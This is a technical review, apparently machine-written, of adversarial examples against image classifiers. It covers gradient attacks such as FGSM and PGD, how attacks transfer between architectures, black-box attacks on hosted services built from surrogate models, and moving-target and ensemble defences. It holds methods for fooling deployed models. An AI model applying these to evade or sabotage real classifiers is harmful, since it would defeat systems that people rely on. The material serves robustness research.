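# Transferability of adversarial examples across model architectures and moving-target defences

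## Adversarial examples, attacker access and the idea of a changing model

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that labels one picture "panda" but mislabels a second picture that looks identical to the human eye. An example built on one network often fools others too, even networks with a different architecture (the layers and how they connect, not the trained weights). Researchers call this transferability. Transferability is far from complete, so in a moving-target defence the defender keeps changing the model that answers, hoping that an input built against one model will fail on the next.

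More exactly, let $f$ be a classifier and $x$ an image with true label $y$ that $f$ classifies correctly. An adversarial example is an image $x'$ with

$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad f(x') \ne y.$$

The perturbation budget is $\epsilon$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm used here, it limits the change to any single pixel; other norms limit other quantities, such as the Euclidean length of the whole change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) admit that such a bound describes many real attackers poorly. Someone writing malware, for instance, needs the program to keep working but has no reason to keep the change small. They still defend the bound because it makes robustness measurable and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail when attackers face looser restrictions.

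### One gradient step, and many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a very cheap recipe for building such an image. A network's loss $L$ is a number that grows as its answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image tells the attacker, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss. The attacker moves every pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction:

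$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. This is the fast gradient sign method.

Their smallest demonstration was a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28 greyscale digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. The model has one weight per pixel, 784 in all, and decides by the sign of the score $w^\top x + b$. If the correct score is positive, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and brightens every pixel with a negative one by the same amount. The score then drops by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, or $784\,\epsilon m$ if $m$ is their average size. At $\epsilon = 0.25$ that is $196m$. Each pixel changes by only a quarter of its range, but all the changes lower the score, whereas the effects of random noise mostly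 cancel. The attack raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%, though people can still read the digits.

For this linear model one step is already the best attack within the budget, since the sign of the gradient is the same wherever you stand. In a deep network the gradient turns as the image moves, so a single long step can go astray. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

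$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. If a pixel has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves it back to that limit. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, a pixel that starts at 0.40 and keeps moving upward goes to 0.50 and then 0.60. The next step would take it to 0.70, but the projection reduces that to 0.65. On the 3-versus-7 model, PGD takes several steps to reach the same image that the single-step method reaches in one.

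Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how reliable this search is. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found many distinct end points with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They acknowledged that their evidence was experimental and not a proof, but PGD became the standard attack for comparison.

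### What the attacker can reach

Both methods use the gradient, which is computed from the model's weights. An attacker who has the weights has white-box access and can run PGD offline for as long as they have computing time, without the defender seeing any of this activity.

Black-box access with queries means that the attacker can submit inputs to the deployed model and see its outputs, which may be a probability for every class or only the top label. Attackers broadly either submit many slightly different images and estimate from the outputs which changes increase the loss, or train a copy of the model on the outputs and attack the copy. The number of queries matters in both cases, because services charge for queries and may notice them.

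An attacker with no queries at all has to build the example elsewhere and send it in blind. Such an attacker usually knows the task, and may know the training data or the rough architecture. Everything then depends on transfer. The model the attacker holds and computes gradients on is the surrogate (many papers write "substitute" or "source"), and the deployed model is the target. The transfer rate from surrogate $s$ to target $t$ is the share of inputs, among those the target first got right, that it gets wrong once the surrogate's perturbation $\delta_s$ is added:

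$$T(s \to t) = \frac{|\{x : f_t(x) = y,\; f_t(x+\delta_s) \ne y\}|}{|\{x : f_t(x) = y\}|}.$$

Published figures do not always follow this definition. Some authors count every error the target makes on the altered images, including those it would have made on the originals, and some count only images that fooled the surrogate first. Counting every error overstates the attack's success, though only slightly when the target is accurate.

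### How transfer came to light

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported adversarial examples in deep networks and also reported that they transfer between networks. They had expected the exact perturbations to be accidents of one training run. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained two small networks with different layer sizes on the first half. They trained a third network on the second half, with the same layer sizes as one of the first two. They built examples with the smallest distortion that fooled one network every time and tested them on the other two, then repeated the test with the distortion scaled up to a root-mean-square change of 0.1 per pixel.

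| Built on | Tested on | Error, distortion about 0.06 | Error, distortion 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100-100, first half | 123-456, first half | 26.2% | 98% |
| 123-456, first half | 100-100, first half | 6.25% | 96% |
| 100-100, first half | 100-100, second half | 5.9% | 43% |
| 123-456, first half | 100-100, second half | 5.1% | 22% |
| Random noise | all three | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

The numbers in the names are the sizes of the two hidden layers. The smallest perturbation that fools one network rarely fools another, but a somewhat larger one can do so almost every time. A transfer rate is therefore of little use unless the perturbation size is reported with it. At the larger distortion, changing the layer sizes gave almost no protection, while training the same architecture on different data gave a good deal. This is a difficulty for defences that rely on changing the architecture.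 However, these were tiny networks without convolutions, and their architectures differed only in the number of units.

Goodfellow and colleagues added that models fooled by the same adversarial example tend to give it the same wrong label. They built examples on a deep network and tested them on a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, their labels matched 84.6% of the time. The researchers suggested that this happens because networks trained on the same task end up with similar, nearly linear behaviour.

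Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) were the first to turn this into an attack on models that other companies hosted. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, they uploaded MNIST to MetaMind, an online service that trained a network and returned only labels, and then attacked the network as an outsider would. They drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, asked the service to label them and trained a surrogate on the labelled images. Next they shifted each image slightly in the direction that most changed the surrogate's output, asked for labels again and retrained. Each round doubled the set, which reached 6,400 images after six rounds. The surrogate was only 67% accurate, yet at $\epsilon = 0.3$ the hosted network misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with the surrogate. When the starting set was 150 real MNIST test images, the figure was 84.24%.

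A side experiment in the same paper bears directly on architecture. Against a target they had trained themselves, they tried nine surrogate architectures at $\epsilon = 0.4$. The surrogate that shared the target's architecture reached 75.74%, and the other eight between 43.48% and 65.95%. Papernot and colleagues describe the effect of architecture as limited. From the attacker's side that is fair, since even the worst choice worked on more than two images in five. A defender might still want those 10 to 32 points. (The matching surrogate was also the most accurate of the nine, so architecture may not deserve all the credit.)

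In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) attacked models hosted by Amazon and Google, using 800 queries each and a logistic regression as the surrogate. The misclassification rates were 96.19% for Amazon and 88.94% for Google. These results are narrower than they may sound. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that customers train the Google service on their own data, unlike the company's ready-made image recogniser.

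### Moving targets in computer security

If an attacker can prepare against a copy of a model, one response is to change the model so that the preparation no longer works. This idea is older than its use on neural networks. NITRD, the United States government's programme for research on networking and information technology, reviewed 238 submissions for its National Cyber Leap Year and chose five directions, which a summit explored in August 2009. One was "moving-target defense", described as "attacks only work once if at all". Zhuang (2015) writes in a doctoral dissertation on the subject that this defence is meant to remove the time advantage an attacker gains when a system never changes.

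The standard example of a moving-target defence is changing a machine's network address. Some computer worms carry a precompiled list of vulnerable machines' addresses. Okhravi, Hobson and colleagues (2014), reviewing the field at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, describe a defence in which the server that assigns addresses grants them only for short periods. When the period ends, the machine gets a new address and the worm's list is out of date.

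The same review also describes the limits of moving-target defences. A public web server has to stay where its visitors can find it, and the number of usable addresses is small, so the attacker's uncertainty is small too. Moving can also make a system less secure. If a program switches between several operating systems, an attacker who must disable all of them has more work to do, but one who needs only brief control of any one of them has several chances instead of one. The security of changing models also depends largely on whether the attacker needs to succeed every time or only once.

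*DeepMTD* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2021) applied the idea to image classifiers in cars and other devices. Each device trains its own new models after it leaves the factory.

### What may stay secret

A description of a moving-target defence has to specify what is hidden from the attacker. In the nineteenth century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher should be secure even when everything about it except the key is public. Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system". The designer of a moving-target defence should likewise presume that the attacker knows how the models are made, what data they are trained on, how often they change and how likely each one is to answer. Only the current draw or the current weights, which serve as the key, may be hidden.

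Carlini and colleagues set two conditions for such a secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying. A new random choice for each query meets both conditions. It is less clear that weights do. Retraining replaces them but takes effort, and the MetaMind attack built a useful imitation of a hidden network from labels alone.

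### Random draws, replacement and votes

Writers use "moving target" and "ensemble" for three arrangements that behave differently. All three have counterparts in older work on computer security, where a defender might send each request to a random web server in a pool, retire servers on a timer, or run them in parallel and compare their results.

In a randomised ensemble the defender keeps a fixed set of models, the model pool, and draws one at random to answer each query. If model $i$ answers with probability $q_i$, an example $x'$ succeeds with probability

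$$\sum_i q_i\,\mathbf{1}[f_i(x') \ne y].$$

In a vote, every model classifies the image and the most common label wins, so the result involves no randomness. If an example fools two models out of five, the vote is always right, but a model drawn at random is wrong 40% of the time. An attacker who can submit the same image five times, with a fresh draw each time, gets at least one error with probability $1 - 0.6^5$, about 92%. If the example instead fools three of the five into the same wrong label, the vote is always wrong, while the random draw is right 40% of the time.

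A defender can also replace models over time, retiring the old ones and training new ones, so that an example built on last month's model has to transfer to this month's. Between replacements the model doesn't change, and the attacker can work on it as on any other fixed model. Song and colleagues call random choice from a small known set of models the weak form of moving-target defence, and the use of models that did not exist when the attacker was preparing the strong form. Defenders can combine these arrangements, as they do when they take a vote among newly made models.

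A vote among models is not in itself a moving target, and early results for voting were discouraging. Goodfellow and colleagues trained and combined twelve networks that differed only in their random seeds. The ensemble misclassified 87.9% of examples built on a single member and 91.1% of examples built on all twelve. More variety helped somewhat. When Papernot and colleagues let five different kinds of classifier vote, including a neural network and a decision tree, examples built on one member fooled the vote at most 44.14% of the time. They had no method for attacking the vote as a whole, so this figure may understate the vote's vulnerability.

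### Adversarial training and adaptive attacks

The main alternative to changing the model is to harden it. Adversarial training builds adversarial examples against the network while it is learning and teaches it the right labels for them. Mądry and colleagues write this as a minimisation with a maximisation inside:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

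The inner part is the attack, which PGD approximates. The expectation is the adversarial risk, the average loss under the best possible attack. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so papers report robust accuracy, the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. In 2017, "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reported that its best networks kept 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, against white-box attacks. Against transfer attacks, the same networks kept more than 95% and 64%. Hiding the weights therefore raised robust accuracy on CIFAR10 by about 18 points, and perhaps less, since a better surrogate would have narrowed the gap. A moving-target defence is meant to restrict the attacker to these weaker transfer attacks.

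Error rates like these are measured against the strongest attack anyone tried, so they can understate the worst case. In an earlier experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network against the one-step attack, and its error under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But examples built on the original, undefended network fooled the new one 19.6% of the time. An attacker with full access can use those examples too, so the worst-case error was at least 19.6%, higher than the 17.9% measured in the white-box test.

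Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed to break a defence using full knowledge of how it works. Standard attacks and their usual settings were developed against earlier defences and may fail against a new one for trivial reasons. For example, a defence may flatten or scramble the gradients so that PGD misses adversarial examples that a different loss function or a query-based attack will find. Against a moving-target defence, an attacker who knows the pool of models would build each example against all of them together. Building examples on one model and testing them on the others measures only transfer between pairs of models.

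## Why a perturbation carries over to another model or fails to

Whether an adversarial example built on a surrogate also fools the target depends mostly on how similarly the two models' losses respond to changes in the image. A short calculation gives this relation for small perturbations.

### The first-order account

Let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the gradients of the surrogate's and the target's loss with respect to the same image. Suppose the budget $\epsilon$ limits the Euclidean length of the change. To raise the surrogate's loss as fast as possible, the attacker moves the full distance along the surrogate's gradient, so $\delta = \epsilon\, g_s/\|g_s\|$. Over such a short distance the target's loss is close to a straight line, and it rises by about

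$$L_t(x+\delta)-L_t(x)\;\approx\;\delta^\top g_t\;=\;\epsilon\,\|g_t\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is the gradient alignment. An attacker who had the target's weights would move along $g_t$ itself and raise the loss by $\epsilon\|g_t\|$. The alignment is therefore the fraction of the white-box damage that survives the transfer. At 0.3, 30% survives. At zero nothing does, and a negative alignment makes the target more confident in the right answer. The length of the surrogate's gradient drops out altogether.

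Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the attacker moves each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of the surrogate's loss gradient. This raises the target's loss at pixels where the two models' gradients have the same sign and lowers it where the signs differ. If all pixels matter equally to the target and the signs agree on 60% of them, the perturbation raises the target's loss by 20% as much as a white-box attack would.

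In a linear classifier the relation is exact. If the target's weight vector has length 1, the target's score equals the image's distance from its decision boundary. Suppose that distance is 0.4 and $\epsilon = 1$. The attacker moves the image a distance of 1 straight towards the surrogate's boundary, which lowers the target's score by $\cos\theta$. The attack carries over only if the cosine exceeds 0.4, which means an angle below about 66 degrees. At a cosine of 0.3, the score falls to 0.1 and the target still classifies the image correctly. But anyone with the target's weights could fool it by moving the image just over 0.4, less than half of $\epsilon$, so a failed transfer is weak evidence that the target is robust.

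If $m$ is the distance to the target's boundary, the condition is $\cos\theta > m/\epsilon$, so doubling the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ halves the cosine the attacker needs. This fits what Szegedy and colleagues saw in 2013. If the surrogate's boundary is also 0.4 away, the smallest perturbation that fools the surrogate is barely longer than 0.4, and it fools the target only if the two gradients almost coincide. A somewhat longer perturbation can fool the target even when the angle between the gradients is much wider.

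Chance alone would not produce such alignment. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero and has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. If one direction is taken as the first coordinate axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1, whose $d$ squared coordinates sum to 1 and so average $1/d$ each. The typical cosine is 1/28, or about 0.036, for a 784-pixel MNIST digit and 0.0026 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) shows that the chance of a cosine of size $t$ or more is at most $2\exp(-\tfrac12(d-1)t^2)$. With $t = 0.4$ and 784 dimensions, that is less than one in $10^{26}$. However, a small alignment can be enough if the target's boundary is very near. At a cosine of 0.05, the attack in the example would succeed on images within 0.05 of the boundary.

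Gupta and colleagues imagined two networks that compute the same function but represent their intermediate results in differently rotated coordinates. The same change to the pixels would harm both equally, but a change to one network's hidden layer, copied into the other, would point in an effectively random direction. They trained ten ResNet18 networks (a standard convolutional design) that differed only in their random seeds on CIFAR10. Pixel perturbations transferred with little loss, while hidden-layer perturbations mostly failed to transfer, although some made at the first layer did. Ordinary adversarial examples can therefore transfer between networks that don't resemble each other internally, provided that the networks' outputs respond similarly to the pixels.

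### Gradient size, alignment and variability

Demontis, Melis and colleagues derived the first-order formula in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) and tested it on small models. They trained targets on 5,900 handwritten digits to tell 8s from 9s, and trained surrogates on 5,900 different ones. The models included linear classifiers, support vector machines, neural networks with two hidden layers of 50 units, and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They trained each kind twice, once with strong regularisation, which makes the learned function simpler and smoother, and once with little or none.

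The size of the target's input gradient, $\|g_t\|$, multiplies the rest of the formula, so a target with a steeper loss should be more vulnerable to any attack, transferred or direct. In every kind of model that could be attacked using gradients, the strongly regularised version had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attack. Gradient size is a guide to vulnerability only within one kind of model. A weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable, presumably because the loss at which the label changes also differs between kinds of model.

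Gradient alignment should predict how much of the white-box damage a transferred attack does. Demontis and colleagues computed it for each pair of models on unaltered digits and compared it with the ratio of the target's error under transfer to its error under white-box attack. The ratio rose with alignment, and the relation was statistically significant. Better-aligned pairs also produced more similar perturbations. Computing the alignment requires both models' weights but no attack, so a defender who owns every model in a pool can do it, though an attacker without access to the target can't.

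The third quantity is the variability of the surrogate's loss surface, meaning how much the loss at a given point changes when the surrogate is retrained on a fresh sample of the same data. If it changes a lot, an attack that raises the loss on one version of the surrogate may be harmless on another. The researchers estimated this variability from ten training sets and found that attacks from more variable surrogates transferred less. The strongly regularised version was the better surrogate for every algorithm they compared. Attacks from surrogates trained on only a fifth of the data did almost as much harm, so an attacker needs little more than a smooth model and some similar images.

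The same tests on DREBIN, a collection of Android applications, gave the same main results, except that random forests behaved differently. In these tests the attack could only add features to a malicious program, so that the program would still work. On the digits, other models' attacks fooled the forests even at small budgets. In one case a tree checked whether a pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. On DREBIN the attack changed only a few features, so it seldom affected all the trees, and the forests held up much better. A decision tree has no useful gradient, so alignment could not have predicted either result. The formula is also only an approximation for deep networks, because their losses are nonlinear within the budget, and the networks in these experiments were small.

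### Overfitting to the surrogate

Variability matters because an attack can overfit its surrogate, much as a model can overfit its training data. PGD climbs the surrogate's loss until it reaches a peak. If the loss surface is irregular, a peak very close to the image may exist only because of that network's particular weights. Demontis and colleagues illustrate this with a complex classifier retrained on different data. The peak disappears and the old attack fails, while an attack built on a smoother surrogate fools both. They also found that attacks on complex surrogates needed smaller perturbations, since the nearest peak was closer. An attack that succeeds quickly on the surrogate may therefore be less likely to transfer.

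An appendix to *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) describes an extreme case. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their input space divides into regions within which the network is exactly linear. One attack searched only the region around the original image, where solving a linear programme could find an adversarial example. It succeeded on 93% of MNIST test digits, but only 17% of the resulting examples fooled a second network, compared with 95% for the plain one-step gradient attack. The edges of these regions depend on the network's exact weights, so there is little reason to expect a solution fitted to them to work on another network. Some of the gap may instead come from perturbation size, because the linear programme can produce smaller changes.

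Attackers can reduce overfitting to the surrogate by averaging its gradients over several versions of an image. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, used an attack that averages over 20 versions, from nearly black to full brightness, and keeps some momentum from earlier steps. They report that it transferred between convolutional networks and transformers in a way that PGD did not. A defender who tests a pool of models with plain PGD may therefore overestimate their diversity, because the failure to transfer is partly due to the weakness of the attack.

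### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

The formula describes one direction, but an image usually has many adversarial directions. Tramèr and colleagues counted them using the fact that the squared cosines between a gradient and a set of mutually perpendicular directions sum to at most 1. If each direction must have a cosine of at least $\alpha$ with the gradient, there can be at most $1/\alpha^2$ of them, rounded down. In the linear example, where the attack needed a cosine of 0.4, this allows up to six perpendicular directions that fool the target with the same budget.

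They built as many mutually perpendicular perturbations as they could on one MNIST network, limiting each one to a Euclidean length of 5, and tried them on another network. (Spread over 784 pixels, that length is a root-mean-square change of 0.18, nearly twice the larger distortion that Szegedy and colleagues tried.) They also drew random mixtures of the successful directions.

| Pair of networks | Directions that fool the surrogate | Directions that also fool the target | Random mixtures that fool the surrogate | Random mixtures that fool the target |
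| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

The counts are averages per image. The more adversarial directions two models have, the more likely they are to share some. The fully connected pair shared about 25. The convolutional pair shared only about two, but the one-step attack still transferred 68% of the time, because an attacker needs only one direction that works. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports a compatible result for single networks. As one adds perpendicular directions, starting with the most vulnerable, the distance to the boundary grows smoothly, with most of the growth in the first few.

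Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, judge it infeasible to map such overlaps for every possible surrogate. They propose using centred kernel alignment instead, which scores how similarly two networks represent the same inputs internally, but they offer no experiments of their own. One reason for caution is that two networks can compute the same function but represent inputs differently. Rotating one network's hidden coordinates leaves the score unchanged and stretching them unevenly can lower it, but neither change need affect transfer.

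Tramèr and colleagues next measured how far apart two models' decision boundaries are. They moved from each test image in a straight line until one model's prediction changed, recorded the distance, and did the same for the other model along the same line. They tried lines towards an adversarial example, a real image of another class, and random noise. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the image. Towards a real image of another class, for instance, the boundary of a logistic regression lay about 4 from the test image, and the other models' boundaries lay within 1 of that boundary.

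This closeness also explains why some early defences did little against transfer. Adversarially training the target increased the distance between its boundary and an undefended surrogate's, measured in the adversarial direction, from 0.32 to 0.63. The surrogate's own boundary was 1.64 away on average, so a perturbation of about 2.3 would typically cross both, and the attack allowed perturbations of up to 5.

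An attacker may not need a surrogate. The same researchers took images of 3s and 7s and shifted each one towards the average image of the other class by a distance of 4, which left the correct digit obvious to the eye. A linear model's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% and a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43%, but a convolutional network's fell only from 99.9% to 76%. Since the perturbation was computed from the data alone, some of the vulnerability that models share must come from the data too.

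Adversarial examples do not always transfer, however, and Tramèr and colleagues built a dataset to prove it. They compared a linear classifier with a quadratic one, which can also use products of pairs of pixels. On ordinary images of 3s and 7s, both were over 98% accurate, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then allowed negative pixel values and marked two pixels at the centre of every image. The two pixels had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. Either pixel on its own is as likely to be positive as negative in both classes, so a linear model learns nothing from the mark. The product of the two pixels identifies the class perfectly, and the quadratic model came to rely on it.

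Both models remained easy to fool. The usual gradient attack worked only on the linear model, and flipping the sign of the two central pixels worked only on the quadratic one. A moving-target defence depends on this lack of transfer between its models. However, producing it here required an artificial mark, and applying both changes to the same image fooled both models at once.

### Predictive but fragile features

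Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer a reason why separately trained models would share weaknesses. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation:

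$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted perturbations. A feature with an average agreement of 0.2 helps on ordinary images, but if an attacker can always lower that agreement by 0.5, it falls to −0.3 under attack and the feature points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use such a feature as readily as one that people can see. Two networks trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same fragile features, and a perturbation that reverses them will mislead both.

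In the experiment behind this claim, the researchers perturbed each CIFAR10 training image until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it as that class. A picture that clearly showed a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these seemingly mislabelled pictures and tested it on normal ones. When they picked the wrong classes at random, the new network's accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for training on the original data and 10% for guessing.

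A harsher version of the experiment used a fixed rule for the labels, so that every dog was labelled, say, a cat. A network that learned what dogs look like from these images would call real dogs cats and get nearly everything wrong, but the new network still scored 43.7%. On a version of the larger ImageNet dataset with broader classes, the two versions of the experiment gave 87.9% and 64.4%. The perturbations must therefore contain real information about the classes that a newly trained network can learn.

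To connect this with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues built the fixed-rule dataset with a ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network, and trained five other architectures on it. ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that learned more from the dataset. This is expected if transfer depends on shared fragile features. But it is a correlation over five architectures, and an architecture that resembles ResNet-50 in some other way might both learn more from the dataset and be fooled more often. The researchers allow for other causes. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who made adversarial examples that exploit no such features. His examples did not transfer, and a network trained on them learned nothing useful, which if anything supports the link between fragile features and transfer.

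In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) dispute how real these features are. They found that fragile features are of little use to systems trained without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image, whereas robust features remain useful. They call the fragile features shortcuts tied to a way of training. This narrows the claim without refuting it, because most image classifiers learn from labelled pictures and could well share the same shortcuts. If Li and colleagues are right, changing how the models in a pool learn might reduce transfer between them more than changing their layers.

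### How architecture enters

Architecture affects transfer by changing which pixel patterns move the loss. A convolutional layer slides small filters over the image, so each output depends on a few neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and updates each one with self-attention, a weighted average over all patches, with weights that depend on the patches' content. If two neighbouring values shift by +0.1 and −0.1, their average does not change, but the output of a filter that subtracts the second from the first changes by 0.2. Averaging therefore damps patterns that alternate quickly, while convolution can amplify them. If much of a perturbation made for a convolutional network consists of fine alternating patterns, a transformer may hardly respond to them.

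Hwang, Han and colleagues, in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, cite this difference, reported in earlier work, as a reason to expect limited transfer, but they did not test it directly. To find out which parts of an architecture matter, they ran PGD on 69 ImageNet classifiers, all with accuracy between 79% and 83%, and scored every pair by how often each model's examples fooled the other. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the score from 13 design choices. The basic type (convolutional network, transformer or a design built from simple fully connected layers) mattered most, followed by the stem, which is the layer that first reads the pixels. Switching to depthwise convolution, which saves computation by filtering each channel separately, made little difference.

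The stem's importance makes sense because every gradient passes through it on the way back to the pixels. If a stem reads the image in separate 16-by-16-pixel blocks, the gradient in each block is a combination of the stem's filters, whatever the later layers do. When Hwang and colleagues grouped the 69 models by transfer, ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that reads 4-by-4 blocks, was grouped with transformers that do the same. It also shares their normalisation and activation functions, so the stem may not be the only reason. Either way, the label "convolutional" or "transformer" does not fully predict which models the same perturbation will fool.

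Transfer can also depend on how the models were trained. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) finds that a shared underlying network mattered more for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for another.

### Shared features and shared geometry

Closely spaced boundaries and shared fragile features are partly compatible explanations. The distance between boundaries describes how alike two models are, while shared features are a proposed cause. The explanations differ on whether using the same features is enough for transfer or the models must also combine them in the same way.

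Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in networks small enough to control completely. Superposition means a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The directions for different features then cannot all be perpendicular, so changing one feature disturbs others.

A small example shows why the arrangement matters. Two networks each take four inputs, which measure the evidence for classes 1 to 4, and compress them into two numbers, a point on a plane. Network A assigns each class a direction from the origin: right for class 1, up for class 2, left for class 3 and down for class 4. Network B does the same but swaps the directions of classes 3 and 4. Each network chooses the class whose direction is closest to that of the point. For the input (1, 0, 0, 0), both place the point on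 the right and choose class 1.

Suppose the input changes to (0.7, 0.3, 0.3, −0.3). Class 1 still has the most evidence. In network A the point moves to (0.4, 0.6), which is closer to "up", so the answer becomes class 2. In network B the changes cancel and the point stays where it was. Network B is just as easy to fool, but with the input (0.7, 0.3, −0.3, 0.3). The two networks use the same four features equally, yet the cosine between the two perturbations is zero.

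Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random seeds and varied only how the inputs were correlated. With independent inputs, each network learned its own arrangement, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs came in correlated pairs, which fixed part of the arrangement, 33% of attacks transferred. Correlations across all inputs gave every network nearly the same arrangement, and transfer reached 98%. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, and so did not need superposition, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

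These results refine the features account by showing that, at least in these toy networks, using the same features is not enough for transfer. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this when they wrote that transfer requires models to use the features in a similar manner. But the correlations in the data determined the arrangement, so the cause still lies largely in the data.

The evidence from real images is more limited than the evidence from toy networks. In vision transformers trained on CIFAR10 with a narrow layer before the output, the arrangement of the classes predicted the shape of attacks with a correlation of 0.89 when that layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, the same as the number of classes. Models of the same architecture trained from different seeds arrived at similar arrangements, but the transfer rates of 5% to 98% come from the toy networks. These results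 don't show whether a convolutional network and a transformer would arrive at a common arrangement.

Awad and colleagues found that adversarial training strengthened transfer. This training discourages fragile features, so it should have weakened transfer if transfer came only from those features. The study averaged the accuracy of eight large target models on examples built on four smaller surrogates, with lower accuracy meaning stronger transfer. The perturbation budget was 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

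| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

These figures include mistakes that the targets would have made on unaltered images, so comparisons down a column are safer than comparisons across a row. Adversarially trained surrogates did better by about 6 points against ordinary targets and by about 35 points against adversarially trained ones. A smoother loss surface could explain an advantage against both kinds of target, since Demontis and colleagues found that perturbations made on smoother surrogates transfer better. The much larger gain against adversarially trained targets suggests that the surrogates also have something in common with them. Awad and colleagues attribute this gain to shared robust features, based on maps showing which pixels influence each model.

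*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) measures how similar classifiers are by comparing where in an image each is sensitive to attack. The similarity was close to zero between two ordinary classifiers, and between an ordinary and an adversarially trained one. Among adversarially trained classifiers it was consistently positive, even across architectures, and transfer followed the same pattern. Plain PGD transferred among these classifiers about as well as the strongest attack in the comparison designed for transfer.

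An attack can transfer between models through robust features as well as the fragile ones that Ilyas and colleagues described. A feature is robust only up to some perturbation budget, and a larger perturbation can still reverse it. Adversarial training seems to make different networks rely on much the same features. A defender who trains every model in a pool this way makes each one harder to attack directly, but probably also makes the models more alike.

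## How much transfer there is between architectures

Published transfer rates between image classifiers range from about 1% to over 90%. The architectures of the two models explain part of that range, and the attack, the target's own vulnerability and each model's training data explain the rest. Early comparisons looked mainly at architecture, and later ones have begun to separate its effect from those of the other factors.

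### Transformers against convolutional networks

*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) compared three groups of classifiers: vision transformers, conventional ResNets, and Big Transfer models (BiT), which are convolutional networks. The transformers and the BiT models were all pretrained on a very large image collection. When the attacker had full access to the weights, the two strongest attacks reduced every model's accuracy to 0%, so mixing the groups could help only if adversarial examples failed to transfer between them.

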